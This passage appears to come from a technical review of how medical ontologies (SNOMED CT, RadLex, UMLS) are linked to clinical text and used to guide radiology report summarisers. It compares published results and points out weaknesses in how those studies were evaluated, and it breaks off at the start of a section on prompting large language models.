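SapBERT is better at shortlisting concepts than at picking the right one from the shortlist. *SNO-PI* (Songsiritat, 2026) measured this on hospital discharge notes in which clinicians had linked phrases to SNOMED CT concepts. SapBERT ranked the correct concept in its top ten for 97% of phrases, but ranked it first for only 29% of phrases whose concept occurred in the training notes and 55% of the others.

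SNO-PI therefore adds several models that rerank the ten candidates using the surrounding text. Each candidate is listed with its full name, two synonyms and its parent in the hierarchy, and the models can also choose "none". The models are trained first to match synonyms to concepts in SNOMED CT, and then on the annotated notes. After both stages, one model ranked the correct concept first for 95% of phrases with familiar concepts and 83% of those with unfamiliar ones.

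Even a reasonable choice of concept can cause problems when a program compares two texts. Blake and colleagues show that two widely used tools, QuickUMLS and MedCAT, assign different identifiers to the same clinical phrase. A developer should therefore use the same linker, settings and ontology release for both the findings and the draft. Giving partial credit for related concepts also helps. Songsiritat notes that the official score treats "renal calculus" as completely wrong when the annotators chose "staghorn calculus", a type of kidney stone.

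### Filtering by semantic type

A search through millions of terms produces many irrelevant candidates. *Improving Broad-Coverage Medical Entity Linking with Semantic Type Prediction and Large-Scale Datasets* (2020) reduces them by predicting what type of thing a phrase refers to and removing candidates of other types. Nützel and colleagues instead use fixed lists that allow four UMLS semantic types for observations and five for anatomy.

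The filter can also select the text a summariser receives. Pourgholamali, Patti and Aliberti (2026), in *A Modular Hybrid Transformer Framework for Trustworthy Radiology Report Summarization*, use SciSpaCy to link selected sentences of the findings to UMLS. They keep anatomical sites, diseases, signs or symptoms, and diagnostic procedures, and remove most other text before a model writes the impression. They also keep words such as "no", "without" and "possible", because removing "no" would turn "no pneumothorax" into "pneumothorax".

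A narrow filter can remove important content. For example, a chest tube is a device, so it is not in any of these four groups, but its position may be the main reason for the X-ray. Songsiritat found that filtering by the tag at the end of each SNOMED CT name, such as "(disorder)", would have removed about 22% of the correct annotations. SNO-PI instead follows the "is a" relations and keeps any concept that falls under clinical findings, procedures or body structures.

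The table compares the main choices in these systems.

| System | Ontology | Matching | Concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAvaney and colleagues, UMLS version | UMLS | Approximate, with a Jaccard ratio of at least 0.7 | No filter described |
| MacAvaney and colleagues, RadLex version | RadLex | Exact | Those at level 8 or deeper in the hierarchy |
| Pourgholamali and colleagues | UMLS | SciSpaCy | Four semantic groups, plus modifiers |
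| Nützel and colleagues | SNOMED CT within UMLS | SapBERT vectors | Nine semantic types |
| Songsiritat | SNOMED CT | Exact terms, a trained tagger and SapBERT, then reranking | Findings, procedures and body structures |

MacAvaney and colleagues chose level 8 of RadLex because the upper levels contain abstract categories such as "anatomical entity", while deeper levels contain specific terms such as "thoracolumbar spine region". This choice suits a summariser that needs a few good keywords. A program that checks drafts for errors needs broader coverage, because it cannot check findings that its filter has removed.

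### Attaching negation, uncertainty, side and time

None of these filters determines whether the patient has the finding. In the annotated notes that Songsiritat used, "no pneumothorax" links to the same concept as "pneumothorax", and so does a mention of a relative's pneumothorax. A linker could therefore get a perfect score on these notes without distinguishing patients who have a finding from those who don't.

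Nützel and colleagues take each entity's status from RadGraph-XL, a newer version of RadGraph. RadGraph-XL doesn't apply negation to anatomy, so from "No consolidations in the lung" only "lung" remains as a positive entity. Their program therefore extends the negation to the related body part. RadGraph-XL also tends to wrongly label short phrases with a single modifier as absent, and they correct this with a simple rule. They run RadGraph-XL on both the whole report and its separate sentences because this made the labels more accurate.

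Change over time needs its own label. *Automated Detection of Cancer-Suspicious Findings in Japanese Radiology Reports* uses a dictionary with separate tables for findings, locations and changes, and codes each change as increasing, decreasing, new or unchanged. None of these codes fits the resolved effusion in the chest X-ray example. Labeling the effusion absent would be correct but would omit that it was present before, which is why the radiologist mentioned it in the impression.

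### Coverage and accuracy on real reports

A linker can match report text only to concepts in its vocabulary. *Using data-driven sublanguage pattern mining to induce knowledge models* cites an older study in which 2.3% of phrases from radiology text matched a RadLex term exactly and another 50.5% matched partly. For UMLS, 10.4% matched exactly and 86.0% partly. Radiologists combine words freely, so a whole phrase is much less likely to be in an ontology than its individual words.

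*LLM outperforms RadLex for expanding terms in radiology reports* (Yee) describes a more recent test by Lee and colleagues, published in January 2026. They measured how much of the terminology RadLex covered in chest CT reports from South Korea, Spain, Turkey and the United States. They then had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, generate about 208,000 spelling variants and 70,000 synonyms. They calculated recall and precision from a manual review of 100 reports from each of five datasets.

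| | RadLex with its own synonyms | With synonyms from the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Terms covered | 67.5% | 81.9% |
| Recall | 64.0% | 81.6% |
| Precision | 100% | 94.8% |

The added synonyms are probably worthwhile for finding keywords, but with them about one match in twenty was wrong. In a program that checks drafts, a wrong match could hide an error by making two different findings look the same.

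Compound terms are much harder to match. In work on the 2021 RadLex tool, a dictionary-based program searched 400 CT, MRI, PET and X-ray reports from a Boston hospital in which every compound term had been marked. With SNOMED CT and a drug vocabulary, it found 16.4% of the terms, and adding RadLex raised this only to 18.8%. The test was strict, because "right upper lobe" counted as two terms, the full phrase and "upper lobe". In the X-ray reports, the missed terms most often ended in "effusion", so even a very common finding occurs in many combinations that the ontologies don't list.

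The researchers then added the missed terms to the dictionary, removed terms that had caused false matches, and tested the revised dictionary on 100 new reports from the same collection. Recall rose from 19.6% to 51.0%, and precision from 73.3% to 82.8%. A list of phrases from local reports therefore helped far more than a second ontology, though it might help less at another hospital.

The gaps are uneven. In *Evaluating the Completeness of RadLex in the Chest Radiography Domain*, Woods and Eng (2011) found a lower match rate for imaging observations in chest X-ray reports, and many of the other unmatched entries described changes, recommendations, or surgical devices and procedures. RadLex has grown since then but still consists mostly of anatomical terms, so a checker that relies on it may miss some errors, such as false comparisons and invented follow-up.

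Most recent results for complete linkers come from other kinds of text. The public SNOMED CT benchmark, for example, uses discharge notes. SNO-PI led it on 18 October 2026 with a score of 0.54. The score is again a Jaccard ratio, averaged over all concepts. For each concept, it is the number of characters that both the linker and the annotators assigned to the concept, divided by the number that either of them did. Agreement between clinicians who annotated the same notes was about 0.85.

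Songsiritat also calculated how much each step contributed to the errors, using an earlier version that scored 0.53. Perfect decisions about whether to link a candidate, and which one, would have raised the score to 0.82. Perfect retrieval would have added 0.06, and perfect phrase detection the remaining 0.12. Rare concepts are the main difficulty, because the 272 annotated notes contain only about 3% of the eligible concepts. A linker trained on radiology reports might do better because their vocabulary is narrower, but this benchmark doesn't test that.

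Nützel and colleagues used radiology reports but tested their linker only indirectly. They trained some image classifiers on labels derived from the linked concepts and others on the usual CheXpert labels. Average accuracy was 0.802 with the new labels and 0.805 with the CheXpert labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linker was evidently good enough to produce useful labels for common chest findings, but using the ontology did not improve overall accuracy.

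### Language models that write the identifier

A large language model can also read a phrase and write a concept number from memory. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on discharge summaries. The ranges show the lowest and highest values among the three models.

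| Task | Distinct codes that do not exist | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the phrases and write their SNOMED CT codes | 25–35% | 68–72% | 32–55% |
| Find the phrases, then choose from five retrieved concepts | 0–0.02% | 16–20% | 23–25% |

Most invented codes occurred only once or a few times, so they made up a smaller share of all codes in the first task, 11% to 18%. Software can catch nearly all of them, because a SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and the models usually got that digit wrong. Looking up each code in the current release would also catch the 4–5% of distinct codes that SNOMED CT had retired.

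Real codes for the wrong concept are harder to catch than invented codes. When Born and colleagues supplied the correct phrases, only 52% of the real codes written by the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the reference. Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes but did not solve this problem. The search offered only five candidates and compared phrases with full official names but not synonyms, so the right concept was probably often missing from the list. SNO-PI's results suggest that a better search would help a lot.

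Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing linker, and that linker produced many of the reference annotations. Precision and recall depend on those annotations, but the counts of non-existent codes don't. Newer models may also have learned more codes, but there is little reason to rely on that when a program can look them up.

Choosing from a fixed set of options is easier than matching text to a full ontology. Ghosh, Karn and colleagues (2023) had models extract standard data elements from chest X-ray and CT reports. A model adapted to radiology reached an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a system based on GPT-4. A hospital that only needs to check a few dozen critical findings may therefore do better with a short list than with all of SNOMED CT.

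### Building a precise meaning from parts

Even the largest ontology can't list every combination of disorder, place and side. SNOMED CT has ready-made concepts for common combinations, such as an effusion in the left pleural cavity, and rules for building others. For an effusion on the left, the parts fit together like this:

pleural effusion, with finding site = (pleural cavity, with laterality = left)

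Software can work out from this expression that the patient has a pleural effusion and that the problem is on the left, so a search for either will find it. *RadLex and SNOMED CT integration* (Marquis, Bossenko and Ross, 2025) used the same principle to describe 622 X-ray and angiography procedures with 19 properties and only 380 SNOMED CT concepts. In *Real-World Applicability of Multiple International Terminology Systems in Oncology*, a study of clinical terms for cancer, 58.9% of the exact matches for imaging tests used a single concept. The rest needed a combination of concepts, which a linker can't produce if it assigns only one identifier to each phrase.

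A flat list of concepts loses these connections, so it can't reveal swapped details, and neither can the simpler RadGraph scores. If the findings describe an infiltrate in the left lower lobe and a nodule in the right upper lobe, a draft that swaps the two locations produces the same list. Recording each finding with its own site and side reveals the swap.

Kale and colleagues noticed that radiologists usually write only parts of long RadLex phrases such as "fat homogeneous background echotexture", so they split the phrases into separate entries. This makes matches more likely but removes the links between the words. Their program restores the links by analysing the grammar of each sentence, including the meaning of each preposition. In "normal in size", "in" introduces a property of the organ, while in "lesion noted in right lobe" it introduces a place. A mistake in this analysis can attach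 a correctly matched side, such as "right", to the wrong finding.

### What a match certifies

When a linker matches a phrase correctly, the ontology shows that the concept exists and how it relates to others. This is enough to reject an impossible statement, such as one about the middle lobe of the left lung, but not to confirm that a finding is true of the patient. Left and right pleural effusions are both valid concepts, so a summary with the wrong side can consist entirely of correct medical terms. MacAvaney and colleagues' RadLex-based summariser sometimes confused left and right, often when the findings mentioned both sides of the same body part.

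The relations in an ontology also differ in what a program can safely infer from them. Kale and colleagues use their ontology to fill in details that a radiologist leaves out when dictating. If the radiologist mentions a lesion in segment VI of the liver, their program adds that it is in the right lobe, which follows from how anatomists divide the liver. If the radiologist mentions acute pancreatitis without details, the program can add the usual signs of the disease, including an enlarged pancreas and surrounding fluid. But this patient may not have those signs, and in an impression they would be hallucinations unless the findings mentioned them.

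## Feeding ontology terms to the summariser

A concept linker can list the medical terms in a findings section. Researchers have given these terms to the summariser as a second input, used them to filter the findings, and hidden them during pretraining so that the model had to predict them. Most of these summarisers beat their baselines on ROUGE. But few of the studies measured factual accuracy, and most also changed other parts of the model, so it is hard to tell how much the ontology contributed.

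### A second encoder for matched terms

MacAvaney and colleagues added a second encoder to a pointer-generator network. Their linker goes through the findings and keeps only the words that match the ontology. In the liver ultrasound report, for example, it might keep "liver" and "gallstones" but skip "shows" and "without". The second encoder turns the m matched terms into vectors u₁ to uₘ. At each step, the decoder computes attention weights b₁ to bₘ for these terms, as it also does for the findings, and forms a second context vector:

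c′ = b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + … + bₘuₘ

The decoder is a recurrent network whose gates control how much of its memory it keeps, overwrites and uses for output. The vector c′ is an extra input to every gate, so the matched terms can influence both the next word and the rest of the draft.

Every term the second encoder receives is already in the findings, so it gets no new medical facts. RadLex or UMLS serves only as a list of words likely to matter, and the network never sees the ontology's synonyms, definitions or relations.

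MacAvaney and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the 41,066 Georgetown reports and tested it on 10%.

| Summariser | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator network | 37.17 | 22.36 | 35.45 |
| With a second encoder for the background section | 36.95 | 22.37 | 35.68 |
| With a second encoder for UMLS terms | 37.98 | 23.14 | 36.67 |
| With a second encoder for RadLex terms | 38.42 | 23.29 | 37.02 |

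The RadLex and UMLS versions both scored significantly higher than the other two networks, but did not differ significantly from each other. The version with the background section is a useful control because it also has a second encoder. It did no better than the plain network on ROUGE-1, so the extra encoder alone probably doesn't explain the gain. A stricter control would give the second encoder non-ontology words from the findings.

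Using both ontologies together lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.26% compared with RadLex alone. Adding terms evidently doesn't always help, perhaps because a longer list contains more words that the impression doesn't need.

A radiologist also rated impressions for 100 of the test reports on a scale from 1 to 5, with the versions in shuffled order. A score of 1 or 2 for accuracy meant a critical error. The RadLex version made critical errors in 5 reports and the plain network in 8. The radiologists' own impressions had none, but those had already been reviewed.

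The gap between 5 and 8 could easily be due to chance. Both networks summarised the same reports, so only the reports in which exactly one of them made a critical error can show a difference between them. If the networks were equally error-prone, either one would be equally likely to have made the error in each of these reports. The calculation depends on how many reports both networks got wrong, so the table covers three possibilities.

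| Critical error by both networks | Only by the RadLex version | Only by the plain network | Probability of a gap at least this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 reports | 5 | 8 | 58% |
| 3 reports | 2 | 5 | 45% |
| 5 reports | 0 | 3 | 25% |

Even in the case most favourable to RadLex, equally error-prone networks would produce such a gap one time in four.

The evidence on completeness is more encouraging, since a net ten reports moved from a score of 3 to 4. The radiologist noticed that the RadLex version often included points related to RadLex terms that the plain network had missed. It was also better at including measurements, which are not in RadLex, so the second encoder seems to have changed the network's attention more generally. The network still sometimes confused left and right, which a flat list of terms could do little to prevent.

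### Selecting the important terms first

Radiologists repeat only some of the medical terms from the findings when they write the impression, so *Attend to Medical Ontologies* (Sotudeh, Goharian and Filice, 2020) trains a tagger to predict which RadLex terms they will repeat. During training, a word in the findings is labelled 1 if it belongs to a RadLex term and appears in the impression, and 0 otherwise. For a new report, the tagger gives each term a probability, and the system keeps the terms above a threshold.

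The chest X-ray example shows a side effect of this rule. The words "pleural" and "effusion" appear in both sections, so they can get the label 1. The findings state that the effusion "has resolved", while the impression has "resolution", so "resolved" gets the label 0. The tagger would learn to select "pleural" and "effusion" without the word that marks the effusion as gone. The decoder can still get "resolved" from the full findings, but not from the selected terms.

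A second encoder condenses the selected terms into a single vector, o. The system then uses o to adjust the vector hᵢ of every word in the findings:

Fᵢ = σ(W[hᵢ; o] + b)

h′ᵢ = hᵢ ⊙ Fᵢ

The brackets join the two vectors end to end. Training sets the matrix W and the vector b, and the function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. If hᵢ is (0.8, −0.5) and the gate Fᵢ is (0.9, 0.1), the adjusted vector is (0.72, −0.05), so the gate keeps most of the first element and nearly removes the second. The decoder uses only the adjusted vectors. The selected terms therefore change how the network represents the findings, whereas MacAvaney and colleagues added the terms as a separate input.

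Sotudeh and colleagues used 107,372 MIMIC-CXR reports, which they split at random. The last column shows ROUGE-1 on the 10,737 test reports.

| Summariser | Uses RadLex | Selects likely words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator network | No | No | 51.20 |
| MacAvaney and colleagues' design | Yes | No | 51.84 |
| Bottom-up summarisation | No | Yes | 52.04 |
| Gate, all RadLex terms | Yes | No | 52.47 |
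| Gate, selected RadLex terms | Yes | Yes | 53.57 |

The new system scored 1.73 points higher than the earlier ontology design. The score rose by about 0.6 points with the gate and 1.1 with the selection of terms. Bottom-up summarisation, a method from work on general text, uses no ontology and restricts attention to words that the summary is likely to copy, whether or not they are medical terms. It did slightly better than the earlier ontology design, so choosing the right words seems to matter at least as much as knowing which ones are medical. No experiment tested the gate with words selected regardless of whether they were medical terms. The tagger also uses SciBERT, a language model pretrained on scientific text, so some of the benefit may come from that pretraining.

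Sotudeh and colleagues also tested the model, without retraining, on 3,366 OpenI reports from another institution. It scored 40.88, slightly above the 40.02 for bottom-up summarisation. But both systems' scores fell by 12 to 13 points, far more than the gap between them. A list of medical terms does little to help a model adapt to another hospital's way of writing impressions.

Two radiologists and a medical student rated 100 of the generated impressions and the corresponding human-written ones from 1 to 3. About 80% of the generated impressions were at least as good as the human-written ones on readability, accuracy and completeness. The raters did not see impressions from a baseline, so their ratings can't show whether the ontology made the impressions more accurate. The study also didn't calculate a factual score.

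### Graphs of clinical entities

A list of terms loses the connections between them. Hu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Word Graph Guided Summarization for Radiology Findings*, tried to preserve these connections with WGSum, a model that represents the findings as a graph in which words are points and links show which words belong together. The language-processing library Stanza identifies anatomy, observations, their modifiers and expressions of uncertainty. WGSum doesn't look anything up in RadLex or UMLS, and Hu and colleagues present the lack of external resources as an advantage.

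The graph contains three kinds of link. One joins neighbouring words in a term, such as "endotracheal" and "tube". Another joins an observation or body part to its modifier, such as "effusion" to "moderate". The third follows the grammar of the sentence, such as "effusion" to "left". A graph attention network then updates each word's vector with a weighted mix of the vectors of the words linked to it, so the vector for "effusion" includes information about its size and side. WGSum gives the decoder two summaries of the graph. One stays fixed and accompanies every decoder input, while the other changes at each step and adjusts the decoder's state.

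Grammatical links improved ROUGE the most, while links within terms added little. So most of the benefit came from knowing how the words in a sentence relate to each other, which a medical vocabulary can't supply for an individual report.

Even so, the graph can lose the details it is meant to preserve, because a repeated word appears in it only once. Suppose the findings describe a small effusion on the left and a large effusion on the right. The graph has a single point for "effusion", linked to "small", "large", "left" and "right", so it no longer shows which size goes with which side. The decoder can still find the right combination, but only in the full text.

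One of the examples Hu and colleagues chose to illustrate WGSum contains an error of this kind. The radiologist's impression describes slight worsening of a partial lung collapse and moderate effusions on both sides. WGSum's draft describes "slight" effusions and worsening collapse, which attaches the modifier to the wrong finding. Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite the moderate effusions as information that their model captured and the baseline missed.

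Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Enhanced Contrastive Learning for Radiology Findings Summarization*, combined a simpler graph with another training method. Their model, WGSum+CL, starts from BioBERT, a language model pretrained on biomedical text. During training, a program makes two altered copies of the vectors for each findings section. In one copy it blanks out the words that have no link in the graph, and in the other it blanks out the key words that do. The model compares the complete findings with both copies, which gives two similarities, s⁺ and s⁻. In simplified form, the added loss is

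loss = −log( exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻)) )

If the two similarities are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the copy with only the key words has a similarity of 0.9 and the copy without them has 0.1, the loss falls to 0.37. This training, called contrastive learning, therefore teaches the model to represent a report mainly by its key words.

Both papers include a factual score, CheXbert F1, for the official MIMIC-CXR test reports.

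| Summariser | ROUGE-1 | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without a graph | 47.16 | 52.39 |
| WGSum | 48.37 | 53.88 |
| BioBERT model without a graph | 47.92 | 53.01 |
| With contrastive learning only | 48.15 | 53.70 |
| With a graph only | 48.29 | 53.50 |
| WGSum+CL, with both | 49.13 | 54.52 |

Each complete model gained about 1.5 points of CheXbert F1 over its own baseline. Confirming a gain this small would take repeated training runs, but the graph and contrastive learning each raised both scores, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation. Three medical experts compared 100 WGSum+CL drafts with those of the BioBERT baseline and preferred WGSum+CL on accuracy, rating 18% of its drafts as more accurate.

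Hu and colleagues praise WGSum+CL for writing "bilateral" before "pleural effusions" in one draft, and trace the word to the phrase "Frontal and lateral" in the findings. But that phrase refers to the two X-ray views and doesn't indicate whether both lungs are affected. Unless another part of the findings mentioned both sides, "bilateral" was a plausible hallucination.

The ROUGE scores in these papers are not comparable with those of Sotudeh and colleagues, who split the reports at random. WGSum scored 48.37 on the official test reports but 56.38 when Hu and colleagues used a random split. This difference of 8 points is far larger than that made by any of the ontology or graph designs. One reason for it may be that the official test reports are longer, with findings that average 71 words, compared with 56 in the training reports.

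Neither graph contains relations from an ontology, such as the "is a" links in SNOMED CT. Sotudeh and Goharian (2023) encode such relations with a graph network connected to BART, so the summariser can receive knowledge that isn't in the report. As in Kale and colleagues' pancreatitis example, a model could wrongly state this general knowledge as a finding in the patient.

### Hiding UMLS terms during pretraining

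*RadBARTsum* (Wu, Hasan and Wu, 2024) uses UMLS only in training, so its summariser needs no linker for new reports. BART originally learned language by reconstructing text with missing or scrambled parts. Wu and colleagues trained it further on 148,451 radiology reports, hiding medical terms that the tool SemEHR had matched to UMLS. In "a left-sided pleural effusion has resolved", for example, the model might have to fill in "effusion". Hiding words at random would have trained the model more on easy words such as "a" and "has".

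Wu and colleagues then trained the model to write impressions from 91,344 MIMIC-CXR reports. They tested it on 2,000 other MIMIC-CXR reports and 300 chest X-ray reports from Stanford. The table shows ROUGE-L scores.

| Extra pretraining on radiology reports | MIMIC-CXR | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.97 | 35.79 |
| Hiding random words | 40.47 | 37.66 |
| Hiding whole UMLS phrases | 41.85 | 37.88 |
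| Hiding single words from UMLS terms | 42.67 | 38.22 |

Comparing the model trained with random words hidden to the one trained with UMLS words hidden comes close to isolating the ontology's effect, since both had the same reports and architecture. Hiding UMLS words added 2.20 points on MIMIC-CXR but only 0.56 on Stanford. With 300 Stanford reports, the smaller gain may be due to chance. About three quarters of the total improvement at Stanford came from the extra radiology text, regardless of which words were hidden.

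Wu and colleagues added 4,950 medical words to the vocabulary of the model that hid UMLS words, but the results don't show whether the random version had them too. The study also didn't test a plain list of frequent clinical words, which might work as well as UMLS.

The study also used no factual score and no human readers. Wu and colleagues report that hallucinations remained the main type of error, and that the model sometimes repeated sentences common in its training data. One would expect this if the training objective is part of the cause, because the final training still rewards likely wording.

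Wu and colleagues' printed example is a CT scan that showed small pneumothoraces on both sides. RadBARTsum mentioned them, but plain BART and BioBART left them out, which is a serious omission. However, RadBARTsum's draft reports no significant abnormality in the soft tissues of the neck and, two points later, a slight prominence of soft tissue in front of the spine. Plain BART's draft rules out a "vascular abnormality", although the findings don't discuss blood vessels. Wu and colleagues call this statement accurate, so a hallucination can go unnoticed even in a published comparison if the reader doesn't check every statement against the findings.

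### Tagging and filtering with UMLS

Naznin, Faruq and colleagues (2025), in *CSTRL*, combined UMLS tags with transfer learning, in which a model first learns a related task. They trained T5 to reconstruct important sentences missing from a report, and then to write impressions. To stop the second task from erasing what the model had learned in the first, they added a penalty to the loss:

R = ½ × (F₁(θ₁ − θ₁*)² + F₂(θ₂ − θ₂*)² + …)

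Here θ₁* is the value of a weight after the first task, θ₁ is its current value, and F₁ measures how much the first task depended on that weight. Changing an important weight therefore adds a larger penalty than changing an unimportant one by the same amount.

For the UMLS part, a program picks characteristic words from the radiologists' impressions and looks them up in the UMLS table of names. T5 then learns to predict the matching tags from the findings. The system attaches these tags to impressions the summariser has already written, so they probably don't affect the wording, though they may help another program process the impression.

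CSTRL reached a ROUGE-1 of 58.1 on a mixture of MIMIC-CXR and OpenI reports. Without the extra training steps, T5 scored 55.9, already well above the 49.1 that Naznin and colleagues list for WGSum+CL on a different test set. Much of the apparent lead over earlier models therefore seems to come from the reports and the choice of T5. The component tests cover the training steps but not the UMLS tags. Naznin and colleagues also calculated two versions of SummaC, a score for whether a source text supports a summary, and these give conflicting results on whether the training steps helped. Five human raters compared only the full model with a smaller version of it, so their ratings don't show whether the UMLS tags helped either.

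In the system by Pourgholamali and colleagues, BART receives only the text that a UMLS concept filter leaves. This is riskier than using the ontology in a second encoder, where the decoder can still find a missed term in the full findings.

In the main results, from 3,955 OpenI reports, the complete system scored 58.19 on ROUGE-1, compared with 13.96 for an extractive baseline. Almost any abstractive model would beat an extractive one by a wide margin. Trienes and colleagues tested a plain abstractive model on a different split of the same collection, and it scored 62.0. The comparison is inexact because of the split, but there is no sign that the UMLS filter raised ROUGE.

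According to the introduction, the paper tests each component step by step and improves on a fully abstractive baseline, but the results contain neither the tests nor the improvements. They also include no factual score, so no measurement supports the conclusion's claim that the design reduces hallucinations. In the one example printed, the findings mention "no definite consolidation", but the generated impression omits "definite" and rules out consolidation. BART can drop a qualification when it rewrites the text, even with a filter that keeps expressions of uncertainty.

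### Guidance from the report's own sentences

If an ontology helps mainly by directing the summariser's attention to certain parts of the report, a simpler form of guidance might work as well. Trienes and colleagues tested this with GSum, a general summariser with a second encoder for guidance. As guidance, they used sentences selected from the findings, which requires no ontology or entity tagger. The decoder attends first to the selected sentences and then to the complete findings.

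During training, a program uses the radiologist's impression to choose the best sentences. For a new report, an extractive model has to predict these sentences. When given one sentence per report, GSum did worse than a model without guidance, because one sentence was too short for 46% of the MIMIC-CXR reports. Trienes and colleagues therefore let the number vary. They tried two classifiers that predict the right number, and a threshold that includes every sentence with a high enough score.

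They also retrained WGSum and WGSum+CL with the original code and evaluated all the models on the same reports. The factual F1 here uses the older CheXpert labeller, so it isn't comparable with the CheXbert scores above.

| Guidance | MIMIC-CXR ROUGE-1 | MIMIC-CXR factual F1 | OpenI ROUGE-1 | OpenI factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 47.3 | 62.0 | 39.3 |
| One sentence | 46.3 | 46.6 | 60.1 | 40.0 |
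| Sentences, number from a simple classifier | 48.9 | 48.2 | 62.0 | 41.7 |
| Sentences, number from a transformer classifier | 49.4 | 50.6 | 62.5 | 39.6 |
| Sentences above a threshold | 49.9 | 49.0 | 62.2 | 40.4 |
| Entity graph (WGSum) | 48.4 | 49.8 | 61.1 | 38.4 |
| Entity graph (WGSum+CL) | 49.5 | 51.1 | 64.7 | 37.2 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the best versions with sentence guidance were about as good as WGSum+CL. The threshold version had a slightly higher ROUGE-1 (49.9 against 49.5), and the version with the transformer classifier had a slightly lower factual F1 (50.6 against 51.1). WGSum+CL also had the advantage of starting from BioBERT, while the sentence-guided models used ordinary BERT. The clinical entities and their links therefore added little beyond what well-chosen sentences provided.

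On OpenI, WGSum+CL scored 2.7 points higher than the unguided model on ROUGE-1 but 2.1 points lower on factual F1. A study that reported only ROUGE would have shown a clear improvement. The drop in factual F1 is not strong evidence that the graph made the impressions less accurate, because OpenI has only 670 test reports, training on it was unstable, and other researchers consider the automatic fact extractors unreliable on this dataset. Even so, the two scores can move in opposite directions, and ROUGE is the main evidence for most of the ontology-based summarisers.

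Trienes and colleagues also tested perfect guidance, in which the program used the radiologist's impression to choose the sentences. ROUGE-1 rose to 58.8 on MIMIC-CXR and 68.8 on OpenI, a far larger gain than any realistic method achieved. Further gains would come from predicting which findings the radiologist will mention. An ontology has little information about that, since it lists both a harmless scar and a dangerous pneumothorax as medical concepts.

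The manual error count is consistent with this. Of the unguided model's summaries, 20% were free of errors, compared with 14% for WGSum and 22% for WGSum+CL. Wrong locations were no less common when the model used a graph.

None of the models in this comparison used RadLex or UMLS, so it shows that sentences can replace a graph of clinical entities but only suggests that they could replace an ontology. The suggestion is reasonable for designs like that of MacAvaney and colleagues, where the ontology only marks words already in the report. It is weaker for RadBARTsum, where the terms determine the pretraining task, and for models that receive relations between concepts.

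### Separating the ontology from the rest of the design

A fair test, which none of the studies below ran, would involve training the same summariser several times and changing only the source of the guidance. One version would receive RadLex or UMLS terms, another the same number of words chosen without an ontology, and a third whole sentences. Radiologists would then check the drafts against the findings without knowing which version produced them, and count left-right errors, lost negations and omissions separately.

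| Study | Source of the terms | What it measured | Did it isolate the ontology's effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAvaney and colleagues | RadLex or UMLS | ROUGE; ratings by one radiologist | Partly; it had no version with non-ontology words from the findings |
| Sotudeh and colleagues | RadLex | ROUGE; ratings by three readers, without a baseline | No; it tested the selection of terms, but not the same gate without RadLex |
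| Hu and colleagues, WGSum | Entity tagger | ROUGE; CheXbert F1; ratings by three experts, without a baseline | No; it used no ontology |
| Hu and colleagues, WGSum+CL | Entity tagger | ROUGE; CheXbert F1; ratings by three experts, with a baseline | No; it used no ontology |
| Wu and colleagues | UMLS | ROUGE-L; BERTScore | Nearly; hiding random words was a good control, but the vocabularies may have differed |
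| Naznin and colleagues | UMLS | ROUGE; BLEU; SummaC; ratings by five readers, without an outside baseline | No; it never tested the system without the tags |
| Pourgholamali and colleagues | UMLS | ROUGE; BERTScore | No; it compared the complete system only with an extractive model |
| Trienes and colleagues | Sentences or an entity tagger | ROUGE; BERTScore; factual F1; error annotation | No; it compared sentences with entity graphs, not with an ontology |

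## Grounding a large language model with retrieved or checked knowledge

Researchers had to train the summarisers in the last section to use ontology terms. A large language model can take the terms in its prompt instead, so a hospital can try an ontology without training a model. Developers can also show the model similar reports, influence its word choice as it writes, or check the finished draft. These methods address different kinds of errors, and some introduce new ones.

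### One report, four methods

Suppose the findings are "Small left pleural effusion, smaller than before. Possible pneumonia in the right lower lobe. No pneumothorax." and a model without retrieved or checked knowledge summarizes them as "Small right pleural effusion. Pneumonia in the right lower lobe. Discussed with the referring doctor by telephone." The summary puts the effusion on the wrong side, omits that it has shrunk, drops the word "possible", and includes a made-up phone call.

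A linker can put concepts in the prompt by turning the findings into a list: pleural effusion (left, smaller), pneumonia (right lower lobe, possible), pneumothorax (absent). The list places "left" next to the effusion, which makes the model less likely to name the wrong side. The prompt can also include definitions, but defining an effusion as fluid in the pleural cavity corrects none of the four errors.

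With retrieval, a program finds earlier reports with similar findings and adds their impressions to the prompt as examples. If most of these examples mention that an effusion has shrunk, the model will probably mention it too. But an example may also include details that don't apply to the current patient, such as a right-sided effusion or a record of a telephone call.

In steered decoding, the model keeps several partial sentences at once, and a program favours those that fit the findings and the ontology. It would probably favour "left" over "right" here because the findings contain "left pleural effusion".

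In a check afterwards, a program splits the draft into statements and compares each with the findings. The first statement contradicts them, the second is too certain and the third has no support, so a model can revise all three. To detect the missing comparison, the program must also look for each finding in the draft.

| Error | Concepts in the prompt | Similar reports | Steered decoding | Check afterwards |
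|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong side | Less likely if the list gives the side | Could become more likely | Usually prevented | Caught |
| Lost "possible" | Less likely if the list gives the certainty | Depends on the examples | Not prevented | Caught if the check covers certainty |
| Missing comparison | Less likely if the list gives the change | Less likely | Not reliably prevented | Caught only by checking the findings against the draft |
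| Invented call | No effect | Could become more likely | Less likely | Caught |

The table follows from how the methods work. No study appears to have tested all four on the same reports.

### Terms and definitions in the prompt

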